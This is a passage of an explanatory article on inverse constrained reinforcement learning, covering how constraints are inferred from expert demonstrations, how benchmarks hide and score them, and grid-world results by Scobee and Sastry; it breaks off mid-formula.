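# Benchmarks for inferring unknown constraints from demonstrations

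## What does it mean to learn a constraint from demonstrations?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the limits an expert respects by watching the expert act. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The agent takes whatever route brings the most reward, even one that a careful person would rule out. ICRL is for cases in which engineers cannot write the limits down and so cannot build them into the training directly. Researchers compare ICRL methods on benchmarks, which are standard tasks in which the designers hide a limit from the learner, supply demonstrations that respect it, and score how the learner then behaves.

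The usual example is driving. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points out that drivers settle on their own speed limit and minimum gap, which depend on the traffic, the rules of the road, the weather and social norms. Nobody has written these limits as a formula. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses cars merging on a highway to show why a fixed gap would not work. The gap can shrink in good weather and slow, dense traffic, but has to grow in bad weather and fast, sparse traffic. Asking drivers for their limits may not help either, which leaves their driving as the evidence. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) observes that in many settings human experts cannot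 express their constraints, because the constraints are part of their expertise.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state $s$ (say, the positions and speeds of the nearby cars), picks an action $a$ (brake, steer), receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory $\tau$ is one run from start to finish.

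A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which measures how far an action in a state counts against the constraint, and a cost budget $\epsilon$, the amount of cost that a policy may incur. The agent then has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\epsilon .$$

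Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces, $T$ is the length of a trajectory, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. A task with several constraints has a cost function and a budget for each. The simplest cost function is 1 whenever the agent violates the constraint and 0 otherwise.

The budget determines whether the constraint is hard or soft. A budget of zero gives a hard constraint, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if the policy incurs none. A budget above zero gives a soft constraint, which limits only the average cost. Suppose each second of following too closely costs 1 and the budget is 5 (ignoring $\gamma$). A driver who tailgates for ten seconds on half of all journeys and never on the rest is within the budget. A driver who does something far worse is also within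 the budget if it happens rarely enough.

Much of the early work on ICRL deals with hard constraints. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) describe a generic car model that covers speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, the law may forbid speeds above 100 km/h, and the engine may be unable to produce accelerations above 4 m/s². Mathematically, the legal and physical limits have the same form, a set of state-action pairs that never appear in that car's trajectories.

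### Copying the expert, inferring a reward, inferring a constraint

The most obvious way to use demonstrations is to copy them. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action in each demonstrated state. In their survey, Liu and colleagues give two reasons to go beyond copying. A small error takes the policy into states the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy, so its errors compound. The policy also transfers poorly to an environment with different dynamics.

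Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward. But too many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Scobee and Sastry note that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any expert's behaviour.

ICRL keeps the reward fixed and infers the constraint. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) justify this by observing that most reward functions have the form "do this task while not doing these other things". The task, such as reaching the destination quickly, is often easy to write as a reward, and the unwritten rules concern what not to do along the way. Their learner therefore receives the reward, the demonstrations, a simulator to practise in and the cost budget, and must find a cost function under which the best policy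 behaves as the expert did.

Most methods and benchmarks in this field assume that the reward is known. Without this assumption, many combinations of reward and constraint would explain the same behaviour, though more than one constraint can fit even when the reward is known. The assumption is also open to doubt, because it is not clear that anyone knows what, for example, a human driver is maximising.

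Whether a learner infers that a place is forbidden or only penalized can affect what it does when rewards change. In a small example from the survey, two routes lead to a goal. The shorter passes through a certain spot and earns 10, the longer avoids the spot and earns 9, and the expert always takes the longer. A constraint that forbids entering the spot explains this, but so does a penalty of, say, 1.5 for entering it, which reduces the shorter route's reward to 8.5. If the reward for the longer route then falls to 8, an agent that learned the constraint still takes that route, while an agent that learned the penalty switches to the shorter one because 8.5 is more than 8.

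### The loop

Most ICRL methods alternate between training a policy under the current guess at the constraint and revising that guess. Anwar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cartoon in which an agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly and two bridges lead there. In the real world, a lion occupies the lower, quicker bridge. The expert has seen the lion and takes the upper one, but the simulator where the learner trains has no lion.

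In the first round the learner has no constraint, so it trains a policy on the reward alone, and that policy crosses the lower bridge. The method then compares the policy's trajectories with the expert's. The expert avoids the lower bridge even though crossing it would have earned more reward, so the method marks that bridge as possibly forbidden. The learner trains again with the lower bridge closed or nearly closed, and now crosses the upper one. The process stops because the learner's behaviour matches the expert's. The learner has learned to avoid the lower bridge, but has learned nothing about lions.

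In a larger environment, one round is rarely enough. In the survey's grid example, the learner first goes straight across to the goal, then finds part of that path closed and takes the next-best one. This repeats until the expert's path is the best one left.

There is evidence that a place is forbidden when a reward-seeking agent would have gone there and the expert did not. The expert's absence alone is not enough. If neither the expert nor the policy ever has reason to cross a field in the far corner of the map, the demonstrations provide no evidence about whether that field is forbidden. The inference also depends on the expert being good at the task, since an expert who took a longer route out of absent-mindedness would produce the same demonstration as one who was avoiding a forbidden place.

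### The likelihood behind the loop

ICRL methods commonly use a feasibility function $\phi(s,a)$ to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether action $a$ is permissible in state $s$. The corresponding cost can be as simple as $1-\phi(s,a)$. The feasibility of a whole trajectory is the product of the values at each step, $\phi(\tau)=\prod_t \phi(s_t,a_t)$.

The method then asks which $\phi$ would make the demonstrations most probable. That needs a model of how experts behave, and the usual one is the maximum-entropy model, which Scobee and Sastry adapted from IRL to constraints. In an environment without chance, it makes the probability of a feasible trajectory grow exponentially with its reward, so that good trajectories are likely and slightly worse ones merely less so. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ independent demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ this gives

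$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid\phi)=\frac{1}{Z_\phi^{\,N}}\prod_{i=1}^{N}\exp\big[\beta\, r(\tau_i)\big]\,\phi(\tau_i),\qquad Z_\phi=\int \exp\big[\beta\, r(\tau)\big]\,\phi(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory, and $\beta$ describes how closely the expert pursues reward. At $\beta = 0$ the expert acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the expert approaches a perfect optimiser. The normalising term $Z_\phi$ adds up the same quantity over every trajectory possible in the environment, demonstrated or not, so that the probabilities sum to one.

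Raising the likelihood mostly means making $Z_\phi$ smaller. The rewards are fixed, and the demonstrations are feasible by assumption, so $\phi(\tau_i)$ should be close to 1 for each of them and the product on the right can change little. $Z_\phi$ shrinks when $\phi$ is low for trajectories that the expert did not take, especially those with a high reward, since they contribute most to the sum.

To illustrate the size of the effect with made-up numbers, suppose the lower bridge earns a reward of 3, the upper bridge 2 and a detour 0, with $\beta=1$. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so $Z_\phi$ is 28.5 and the model gives the upper bridge a probability of 0.26. Ten demonstrations that all cross the upper bridge then have a likelihood of about 1.4 in a million. Closing the lower bridge reduces $Z_\phi$ to 8.4 and raises the probability of the upper bridge to 0.88. The likelihood of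 the ten demonstrations rises to 0.28, an improvement by a factor of about 200,000. Closing the detour instead raises the likelihood only to about two in a million, because the model already gave the detour a low probability.

In the same example, closing both the lower bridge and the detour gives the demonstrations a probability of 1. Maximising the likelihood alone therefore favours forbidding everything the expert did not do, which brings back the copying that ICRL was supposed to improve on. To prevent this, methods add a term that penalises larger constraints. Anwar and colleagues use one that pulls $\phi$ towards 1. In the example, closing the detour as well as the bridge multiplies the likelihood by less than 4, so a method with a moderate penalty closes only the bridge.

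For a finite grid a program can try out candidate constraints one at a time. With continuous states and actions there are too many, so Anwar and colleagues represent $\phi$ by a neural network and adjust it along the gradient of the log-likelihood:

$$\nabla\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\log\phi(\tau_i)\;-\;N\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla\log\phi(\tau)\big].$$

This is the same loop in symbols. The first term raises $\phi$ along the expert's trajectories, and the second lowers it along the trajectories of $\pi_\phi$, the policy trained under the current $\phi$. The two terms cancel in states that both the expert and the policy visit, and $\phi$ stops changing once the policy behaves like the expert. The cancellation is less exact in practice. The survey reports that overlap between the two sets of states can produce conflicting updates, which slow training and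 leave some safe states mislabeled.

The policy step involves a further compromise. A neural network's output never quite reaches 1, so every action has a small cost, and no policy would satisfy a budget of exactly zero. Anwar and colleagues instead use a very small positive budget, which makes their hard constraint a tight soft constraint during training.

Papadopoulos and Vouros object to multiplying $\phi$ over a whole trajectory because one doubtful step can lower the score of the entire trajectory, which pushes the agent towards excessive caution. Their concern holds for long trajectories, since a hundred steps at 0.99 each multiply to 0.37, and a thousand to about 0.00004. They also warn that the agent can be too incautious. Where $\phi$ is near 0.5 because the demonstrations have little bearing on a state, a large enough reward can still make the trajectory look attractive. Their algorithm,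 SafeQIL, assesses safety state by state so that an agent can recover after a doubtful step, and it does not try to reconstruct the constraint.

This stems from an ambiguity in what $\phi$ measures. In the benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues define it as the probability that an action is safe, but then explain "safe" as within the range of what the expert demonstrated. These two meanings agree if the expert has been everywhere worth going, but with only a few hours of recorded driving they may differ, and a learner can do well by one and badly by the other.

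### Why existing safety tests do not cover this

Safe reinforcement learning, the neighbouring field that trains agents under constraints, already has well-developed benchmarks built on the CMDP, but these are for a different problem with different inputs.

| Approach | What the learner receives | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | Demonstrations | A policy |
| IRL | Demonstrations, an environment | A reward function, then a policy |
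| ICRL | Demonstrations, an environment, the reward, the budget | A constraint and a policy that respects it |
| Safe reinforcement learning | An environment, the reward, the cost, the budget | A policy |

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early suite of this kind. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its 18 environments, in which simulated robots have a reward function for the task, separate cost functions for safety, and a cost threshold that a human chooses. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the collection with more robots and tasks. A robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard area, touches a pillar, or knocks a fragile vase. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt tasks of this sort to run on graphics processors. Every task in *CRAX* has a cost signal beside the reward, and a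 policy there counts as safe if its cost per episode stays below 25.

In all three suites, the learner learns where the limit is by crossing it. A robot that drives into a hazard area immediately receives a cost, and it can do so thousands of times in simulation until it has learned the boundary. An ICRL learner that drives through the same area receives only reward, with no cost to mark the violation.

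So the scores on these suites measure how well an algorithm trades reward against a cost that it can observe. That alone is hard. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and none was best on all of them. The method that stayed within the threshold most often, in 96% of cases, earned the highest reward of any safe method in only 2 of the 24. ICRL methods need an algorithm of this type for the policy half of their loop, so a poor ICRL result may come from the optimiser rather than the inference.

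Ray and colleagues address the criticism that constrained learning only moves the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function, where a designer's mistake can be just as dangerous. They answer that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. That seems right, but Safety Gym does not test it.

A researcher could adapt any of these suites by withholding the cost from the learner. The bigger obstacle is that the environments came without expert demonstrations. According to the benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues, earlier ICRL researchers picked an environment, added a constraint and generated the demonstrations themselves. Unless they tuned the generator carefully, it was hard to tell how much the quality of the demonstrations had affected the result.

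*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 75,000 recorded trajectories from 38 tasks, 21 of them from Safety-Gymnasium. The collection is meant for learners that train on stored data and are given the cost, so the recordings include a costs entry that marks violations. Liu, Guo and colleagues drew the trajectories from policies with many different cost thresholds and thinned out near-duplicates to keep a wide spread of cost and reward. Trajectories with high reward and high cost are useful there as examples of tempting but unsafe behaviour. An ICRL learner would treat them as expert behaviour and infer that the states they pass through are allowed. To reuse the collection for ICRL, a designer would have to choose one cost limit, keep only the trajectories that respect it, and remove the costs entry.

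## How can a benchmark hide a constraint and still score the answer?

To score an inferred constraint, a benchmark designer has to know the true one, and the only sure way to know it is to choose it and then produce an expert that obeys it. Every hidden constraint in these tests is therefore one that somebody could write down. Recordings of real experts are plentiful for driving, but the constraints behind them are unknown. Suppose an ICRL learner studies a thousand recorded drivers and concludes that they keep at least 18 metres from the car ahead. Nobody knows what gap those drivers had in mind, or whether they all had the same one, so nobody can say whether 18 metres is right. Liu and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using real-world recordings as the expert demonstrations in their benchmark.

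### Hand-made tests

Before there was a shared benchmark, researchers devised a separate test for each paper. Most used grid worlds, where they put obstacles on a small map and checked whether a learner could locate them by watching an expert go around them. Others used robot arms, quadrotors or humanoid hands, but Liu and colleagues point out that these robots differed between groups and are not commonly available.

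Anwar and colleagues moved the idea into simulation with two robots from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of reinforcement learning tasks. HalfCheetah runs on two legs and Ant on four. Both earn reward for covering distance, and both move backwards more easily than forwards. Anwar and colleagues therefore forbade every position with $x$ below −3, a region that a robot trained on reward alone would run straight into. They measured reward in a constrained version of the environment, where an episode ended as soon as the robot entered that region.

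Liu and colleagues kept this design for their own robot tasks, including the line at −3. Their main addition was a common set of demonstrations for each task, so one method cannot outscore another because it was given demonstrations from a better expert.

### Making the demonstrations

The procedure has six steps.

1. The designers take an existing environment and add a constraint, as a cost function that returns 1 for a violating step and 0 for any other.
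2. They train an informed agent, which receives this cost along with the reward.
3. They run the trained agent and record its episodes, checking each one against the constraint.
4. They discard every episode that contains a violation, and go on recording until they have enough clean ones.
5. They remove the cost and give the learner the clean episodes, the reward, and the environment to practise in.
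6. They run the learner's policy and bring the cost back, this time only to count violations.

Xu and Liu (2024) reused this method in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, building their code on the benchmark's. They instruct users who want new demonstrations to train an expert on the true constraint and then sample its trajectories.

Discarding the episodes that violate the constraint does not ensure that the remaining demonstrations are good. Liu and colleagues say that nothing guarantees that the recorded episodes earn the highest possible reward, and in some of the easier environments the learners did better than the informed agent. The inference, however, relies on the expert being good at the task. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) prove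 a version of the principle that if the expert's trajectory is the best one possible under the constraint, any trajectory that starts from the same state and earns more must break the constraint somewhere. With a mediocre expert this does not follow, because the better trajectory may be a permitted one that the expert missed.

Step 4 also works only if the constraint is hard. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee et al., 2022) gives the example of a soft limit of 3 units of energy, averaged over runs. An expert can meet this limit by using 2 units on half of its runs and 4 on the rest. If a designer discards every run above 3, the remaining demonstrations average 2, and a learner would infer a tighter limit than the expert was under.

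### How the informed agent learns

Liu and colleagues train the informed agent with PPO-Lagrange. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps and restricts how far each update can move it. The Lagrange part turns the constraint into a price. The agent maximises $r(s,a)-\lambda\,c(s,a)$, so each unit of cost takes $\lambda$ off its reward. After each round of practice the algorithm compares the average cost per episode, $J_c$, with the budget $\epsilon$, and adjusts the price:

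$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-\epsilon)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast the price moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, accordingly describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violation, which rises while the agent is over budget and can fall once the agent is comfortably within it.

A made-up example shows how this works and how it goes wrong. Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns an extra 3 per step, the agent spends ten steps per episode on it, the budget allows one, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The penalty per step starts at 0, and each update adds $0.1\times(10-1)=0.9$, so after four updates it is 3.6. The shortcut now loses 0.6 per step, and the agent stops using it. The penalty then falls by 0.1 per update, and after seven more updates it is 2.9. The shortcut now gains 0.1 per step, so the agent goes back to it.

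A real policy changes more gradually than this, but oscillation is a known weakness of the method. The textbook mentions a remedy by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, who add terms to the update to reduce the overshoot. Gaurav and colleagues avoid Lagrange multipliers because of the oscillation. Liu and colleagues warn that the outcome depends on the starting value of $\lambda$ and the learning rate, and that the trained agent may not consistently satisfy even a constraint it has been given. They therefore have to check the informed agent's episodes before using them.

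The informed agent uses PPO-Lagrange, as do most of the ICRL methods in the benchmark, but it is given the true cost. It therefore serves as a control for those methods. If it also breaks the constraint, their violations may have little to do with how well they inferred the constraint.

Zhang and colleagues measured this floor in four simulated mazes. A planner found routes using a map marked with the true forbidden areas, and a simple controller followed those routes. The controller clipped corners, so even with a perfect map it spent between 1.8% and 6% of its time steps in forbidden areas in three of the mazes.

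### Does the constraint matter?

A hidden constraint can be well defined and still be useless as a test. If the designers forbid a region where no agent would go anyway, a learner that infers nothing will satisfy the constraint and get a full score.

Liu and colleagues therefore compare the informed agent with an uninformed one, trained by ordinary PPO on the reward alone. The uninformed agent should break the constraint to earn more reward, while the informed agent should keep it and usually earn less. The learner infers the constraint from the reward the expert gives up, so a constraint that doesn't reduce the expert's reward leaves little trace in the demonstrations.

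The comparison also detects constraints that are too severe. If the informed agent cannot do the task within the limit, it cannot supply useful demonstrations, and the learner has no good behaviour to recover.

### The Biased Pendulum

In the simplest of the benchmark's robot tasks, a cart balances a pole, and the episode ends when the pole falls or after 100 steps. The reward depends on the cart's position $x$, and the hidden constraint forbids the cart from going too far left.

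| Position of the cart | Reward per step | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x \ge 0$ | 0.1 | Yes |
| $-0.01 < x < 0$ | Rises from 0.1 to 1 as the cart moves left | Yes |
| $-0.015 < x \le -0.01$ | 1 | Yes |
| $x \le -0.015$ | 1 | No |

A cart earns 10 for balancing on the right for a whole episode and 100 for spending the episode at −0.01 or further left. Liu and colleagues say that an agent that has found the true limit will move into the band between −0.015 and −0.01 and stay there.

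The agent is rewarded for moving the cart left, but only as far as −0.01, so crossing the limit at −0.015 earns nothing extra. An uninformed agent still crosses it, because it has no reason to keep a wobbling cart within a band 0.005 wide. An informed agent with perfect control could stay in the band without losing reward. Any reward that a real informed agent loses comes from the difficulty of balancing in so small a space, perhaps because it stays further right to be safe.

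This makes the evidence for the constraint weaker than it looks. The demonstrations show only that the expert stayed out of a region where it would have earned just as much, not that it gave up reward to do so. This still counts as evidence under the maximum-entropy model, which gives equally rewarding trajectories equal probability, so some should stray left if there is no constraint. But if the expert is a perfect optimiser, it may have settled in the band even without a constraint.

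Different inferred limits can also earn the same score. Any limit between −0.01 and −0.015 allows full reward without a violation, so −0.011 can score as well as −0.0149. But a limit slightly stricter than −0.01 lowers the score considerably. If the reward rises linearly, a learner that stops at −0.005 earns 0.55 per step, or 55 per episode.

### Counting violations

The benchmark's violation rate is the probability that a policy breaks the constraint at some point in an episode. *ILCL* (2025), which introduces a method for inferring constraints expressed in logic, also counts an episode as a violation if any time step breaks the true constraint. Anwar and colleagues instead report the average number of violations per time step. Zhang and colleagues also count violating time steps, as a fraction in the mazes and as a total per 1,000-step episode for their simulated robots.

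These conventions can rank two learners in opposite orders. Suppose one robot steps over the line for a single step in each of ten 100-step episodes, while another respects the line in nine episodes and spends all of the tenth beyond it. The first robot has a violation rate of 100% by episode but 1% by step. The second robot's rate is 10% by either count. Which robot is preferable depends on what is on the other side of the line, and neither count measures how far over it the robot went.

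Counting by episode also makes long tasks look worse. If a policy has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the constraint at each step, it will break it in about 10% of 100-step episodes, 39% of 500-step episodes and 63% of 1,000-step episodes. The benchmark's robot tasks include all three lengths, so violation rates from different tasks cannot be compared directly. In tasks where a fall ends the episode, a robot that falls early also has fewer chances to break the constraint.

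A low violation rate also means little without a measure of how well the agent performs the task. In one of the mazes that Zhang and colleagues used, an agent trained with an imitation method called IQ-Learn spent only 0.1% of its time steps in forbidden areas, but reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starting points.

### Two meanings of "feasible reward"

Total reward alone can't serve as the other half of the score, because breaking the constraint often increases it. In another maze, the planner with the true map had an average return of −68.3. The same planner had a better return of −45.6 when it used a map from SMODICE, an imitation method that Zhang and colleagues adapted to produce maps, but it spent 23% of its time steps in forbidden territory.

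Liu and colleagues deal with this by reporting feasible reward, which they define as the reward that the agent collects before violating any constraint. In the captions to their results, however, they describe it as the reward from trajectories without a violation.

The difference can be large. Suppose a learner runs ten 100-step episodes and earns 1 per step. Six episodes have no violations, and in the other four it first breaks the constraint after 50 steps. Counting reward up to the first violation gives an average of $(6\times100+4\times50)/10=80$. Counting only the episodes without violations gives 60 if the other four count as zeros, and 100 if they are left out. A second, more cautious learner never breaks the constraint and earns 0.7 per step.

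| Measure | Bolder learner | Cautious learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violation rate | 40% | 0% |
| Reward before the first violation | 80 | 70 |
| Reward from clean episodes, others counted as zero | 60 | 70 |
| Reward from clean episodes, others left out | 100 | 70 |

The cautious learner wins only if episodes that violate the constraint count as zero. Leaving those episodes out is the worst option, because violations then don't lower the bolder learner's score.

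Judging by the published results, the benchmark seems to count reward up to the first violation, at least in the Biased Pendulum. One learner broke the constraint in every test episode there but still has a feasible reward of 0.85. It would have none if only episodes without violations counted. Anwar and colleagues did something similar when they ended an episode at the first violation.

Even this version is flawed when the reward can be negative, as it can in the benchmark's driving tasks. An agent that loses reward at every step improves its score by breaking the constraint early, because later losses don't count.

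### What a score for behaviour leaves out

Following Anwar and colleagues, Liu and colleagues judge an inferred constraint by the policy it produces, so neither metric measures the constraint itself. The constraint passes if the policy earns reward and rarely breaks the hidden limit. This is practical because the learned constraint is a neural network that may take more than a hundred inputs, and comparing it with the true one everywhere would be difficult. But the policy visits only a small part of the environment, and the learned constraint can be wrong everywhere else without affecting the score.

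The theory also guarantees the right behaviour but not the right constraint. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised form of their method ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert, provided that only one policy achieves the expert's reward. They explain that this happens because every other trajectory eventually becomes infeasible. A learner could therefore forbid everything except the expert's route and still score perfectly on the original task.

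In experiments by Anwar and colleagues, a baseline adapted from imitation learning did as well as their method on HalfCheetah and Ant. When they applied the constraints learned from Ant to two other robots, the baseline's constraint still prevented every violation, but the robots earned less reward than ones trained with no constraint. The baseline's constraint had apparently forbidden far too much, which the scores on the original task had not shown.

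Zhang and colleagues instead score the constraint itself in their mazes. They lay a 161 by 161 grid of positions over each maze and compare the region the learner marks as forbidden with the true forbidden region. The score is the area in both regions divided by the area in either, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 and 0.38 for two others.

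More accurate maps did not always lead to fewer violations. The method's worst map, with an overlap of 0.59, led to violations in 4.2% of time steps, while its best, with an overlap of 0.82, led to violations in 8%. This reversal may mean little, because the mazes differ and the results vary a good deal between runs. Still, it suggests that neither score can substitute for the other.

The overlap score also hides differences in how much each method forbids. To put all the methods on the same scale, Zhang and colleagues count the 15% of positions with the highest learned cost as forbidden. Every method therefore forbids the same total area, even if one would otherwise have forbidden much more. For their simulated robots, which have many more dimensions than a maze, they go back to scoring behaviour. Liu and colleagues plot the learned cost against the one coordinate that matters in each robot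 task, but the plots are for visual inspection and aren't scored.

### Limits chosen by trial

Liu and colleagues set each limit in the benchmark by trial and error, looking for one that the uninformed agent would break and the informed agent could work within. In the driving tasks, this led them to reject stricter and more realistic limits.

The selection makes the tests easier than the problem they represent. It removes constraints that hardly affect the reward, although real experts presumably respect many of those. It also removes constraints that PPO-Lagrange cannot handle, which suits learners that depend on the same algorithm. The remaining tasks are still not trivial, since the learner in the Ant task has 113 inputs and has to discover that only one position coordinate matters and roughly where its limit lies. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their hidden constraints are mostly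 linear. A method that fails these tests has a serious problem, but success shows only that it can infer constraints the designers had already checked would show up in the demonstrations.

Outside a benchmark, nobody can make that check in full, because training an informed agent requires the cost function, which is unknown. An engineer with recordings of experts can still train an uninformed agent and see where its behavior differs from theirs, which is how the ICRL loop begins.

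## Can learners recover the exact constraint in a grid world?

On a small grid, a constraint can be as simple as a list of forbidden cells, so a researcher can compare the inferred map directly with the true one. A program can also compute the best policy almost exactly and check every candidate cell, so if a learner still gets the map wrong, the cause is probably the inference or the demonstrations.

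### Adding one constraint at a time

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts with no hidden constraints and adds them one by one. Each candidate constraint forbids a single state, action, or feature. A feature is a property that several state-action pairs share, such as crossing blue ground. Each round has five steps.

1. Using the maximum-entropy model, compute how an expert would behave under the constraints found so far.
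2. For each candidate, compute the share $q$ of the expected trajectories that would break it at least once.
3. Discard every candidate that any demonstration breaks.
4. Pick the remaining candidate with the largest $q$.
5. Check how much it improves the fit to the demonstrations. If the improvement is too small, drop the candidate and stop.

Forbidding trajectories with total probability $q$ raises each demonstration's probability from $p$ to $p/(1-q)$, so the algorithm looks for the largest $q$. A trajectory that stays in a cell for five steps should count only once toward $q$, but the standard calculation counts each visit, so Scobee and Sastry had to modify it.

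Step 3 follows from the same model. A trajectory that breaks a constraint has zero probability, and the probability of a set of demonstrations is the product of the probabilities of its trajectories, so one such trajectory makes it zero. The algorithm is therefore fragile. If 99 demonstrations go around a forbidden cell and one enters it, the algorithm can never select that cell as a constraint.

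Picking one constraint at a time avoids searching every possible set of forbidden cells, of which a 9 by 9 grid has about $2.4\times10^{24}$. Scobee and Sastry prove that after $i$ rounds, the selected constraints rule out at least $1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$ of the probability that the best $i$ constraints could have ruled out. This bound is 75% after two rounds, 70% after three, and never less than 63%. The selected constraints can meet it without being true, because it covers only how much behaviour they rule out.

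The fit in step 5 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrated trajectories and the predicted ones:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{\tau} P_{\mathcal{D}}(\tau)\,\log\frac{P_{\mathcal{D}}(\tau)}{P_{C}(\tau)} .$$

Here $P_{\mathcal{D}}(\tau)$ is the share of demonstrations that follow trajectory $\tau$, and $P_C(\tau)$ is its probability under the constraints $C$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. The algorithm stops when adding the next constraint would reduce the divergence by no more than a chosen threshold.

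### Three routes to a goal

Suppose three routes lead to a goal, with rewards of −2 (short), −4 (middle) and −6 (long). Each passes through a cell that the others avoid, and every demonstration takes the middle route. With $\beta=1$, the model gives these probabilities:

| Forbidden | Short | Middle | Long | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 2.14 |
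| Short route | 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.13 |
| Short and long routes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm cannot forbid the middle route, because the demonstrations use it. In the first round it forbids the short route, which accounts for most of the probability, and the divergence falls by about 2. In the second round only the long route is left to forbid, and forbidding it would reduce the divergence by another 0.127. The algorithm stops here if the threshold is 0.2, but it forbids the long route too if the threshold is 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments.

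Yet the demonstrations give no reason to think the long route is unsafe. An expert who always takes the best allowed route would choose the middle one whether or not the long one was allowed. Forbidding the long route raises the likelihood only because the modeled expert is slightly erratic and would take it 12% of the time if it were allowed.

If the expert is that erratic, enough demonstrations do provide evidence that the long route is closed. If it were open, ten demonstrations would all take the middle route with a probability of 0.28, but a hundred would do so with a probability of only about three in a million. These probabilities depend heavily on $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 2, the expert in the model takes an open long route only 1.8% of the time, and a hundred demonstrations would all take the middle route with a probability of 0.16. Scobee and Sastry assume that the reward is already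 scaled to match how erratic the expert is.

The stopping rule also doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. The table would look the same with one demonstration as with a hundred, so at a threshold of 0.1, a single trip along the middle route is enough for the learner to forbid the long route. Scobee and Sastry chose the KL divergence partly for this property, because the probability of a set of demonstrations changes with its size even if each demonstration is equally likely. But the size of the set matters when judging whether a route's absence is evidence of a constraint.

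### Results on a 9 by 9 grid

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9 by 9 grid, where an agent moves from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right in straight or diagonal steps. The reward is the negative of the distance travelled. Some cells produce a "green" or "blue" feature, and the hidden constraints include states, actions and features.

From 100 simulated demonstrations, with the threshold at 0.1, the algorithm selected constraints of all three kinds, and they matched the true ones. However, it missed a hidden constraint that forbids moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed, so the model already predicted that the move would probably be absent from the demonstrations.

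Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten draws. They measured the false positive rate, the proportion of selected constraints that were not in the true system. It fell with more demonstrations and rose with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted behaviour matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the constraints were false. This is the same problem as with the long route. A few demonstrations leave most of the grid unvisited, and a low threshold lets the algorithm treat the unvisited parts as forbidden.

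The false positive rate does not penalise missed constraints, so an algorithm that finds one true constraint out of ten and stops has a perfect rate of zero. The test also favoured the algorithm because Scobee and Sastry sampled the demonstrations from the same maximum-entropy model that the algorithm uses. Its assumptions about the expert were therefore exactly right, which they would not be for a human expert.

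### Several maps for one path

Liu and colleagues' survey illustrates the problem with three maps on which the expert takes the same detour. All three have a barrier across the middle row, which explains the detour, but the top and bottom rows can differ because they have little influence on the expert's path. The true constraint is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the demonstrations and the known reward do not single it out.

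The usual response is to prefer the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour. The survey expresses this as maximising

$$\log P(C)-\alpha\,|C| ,$$

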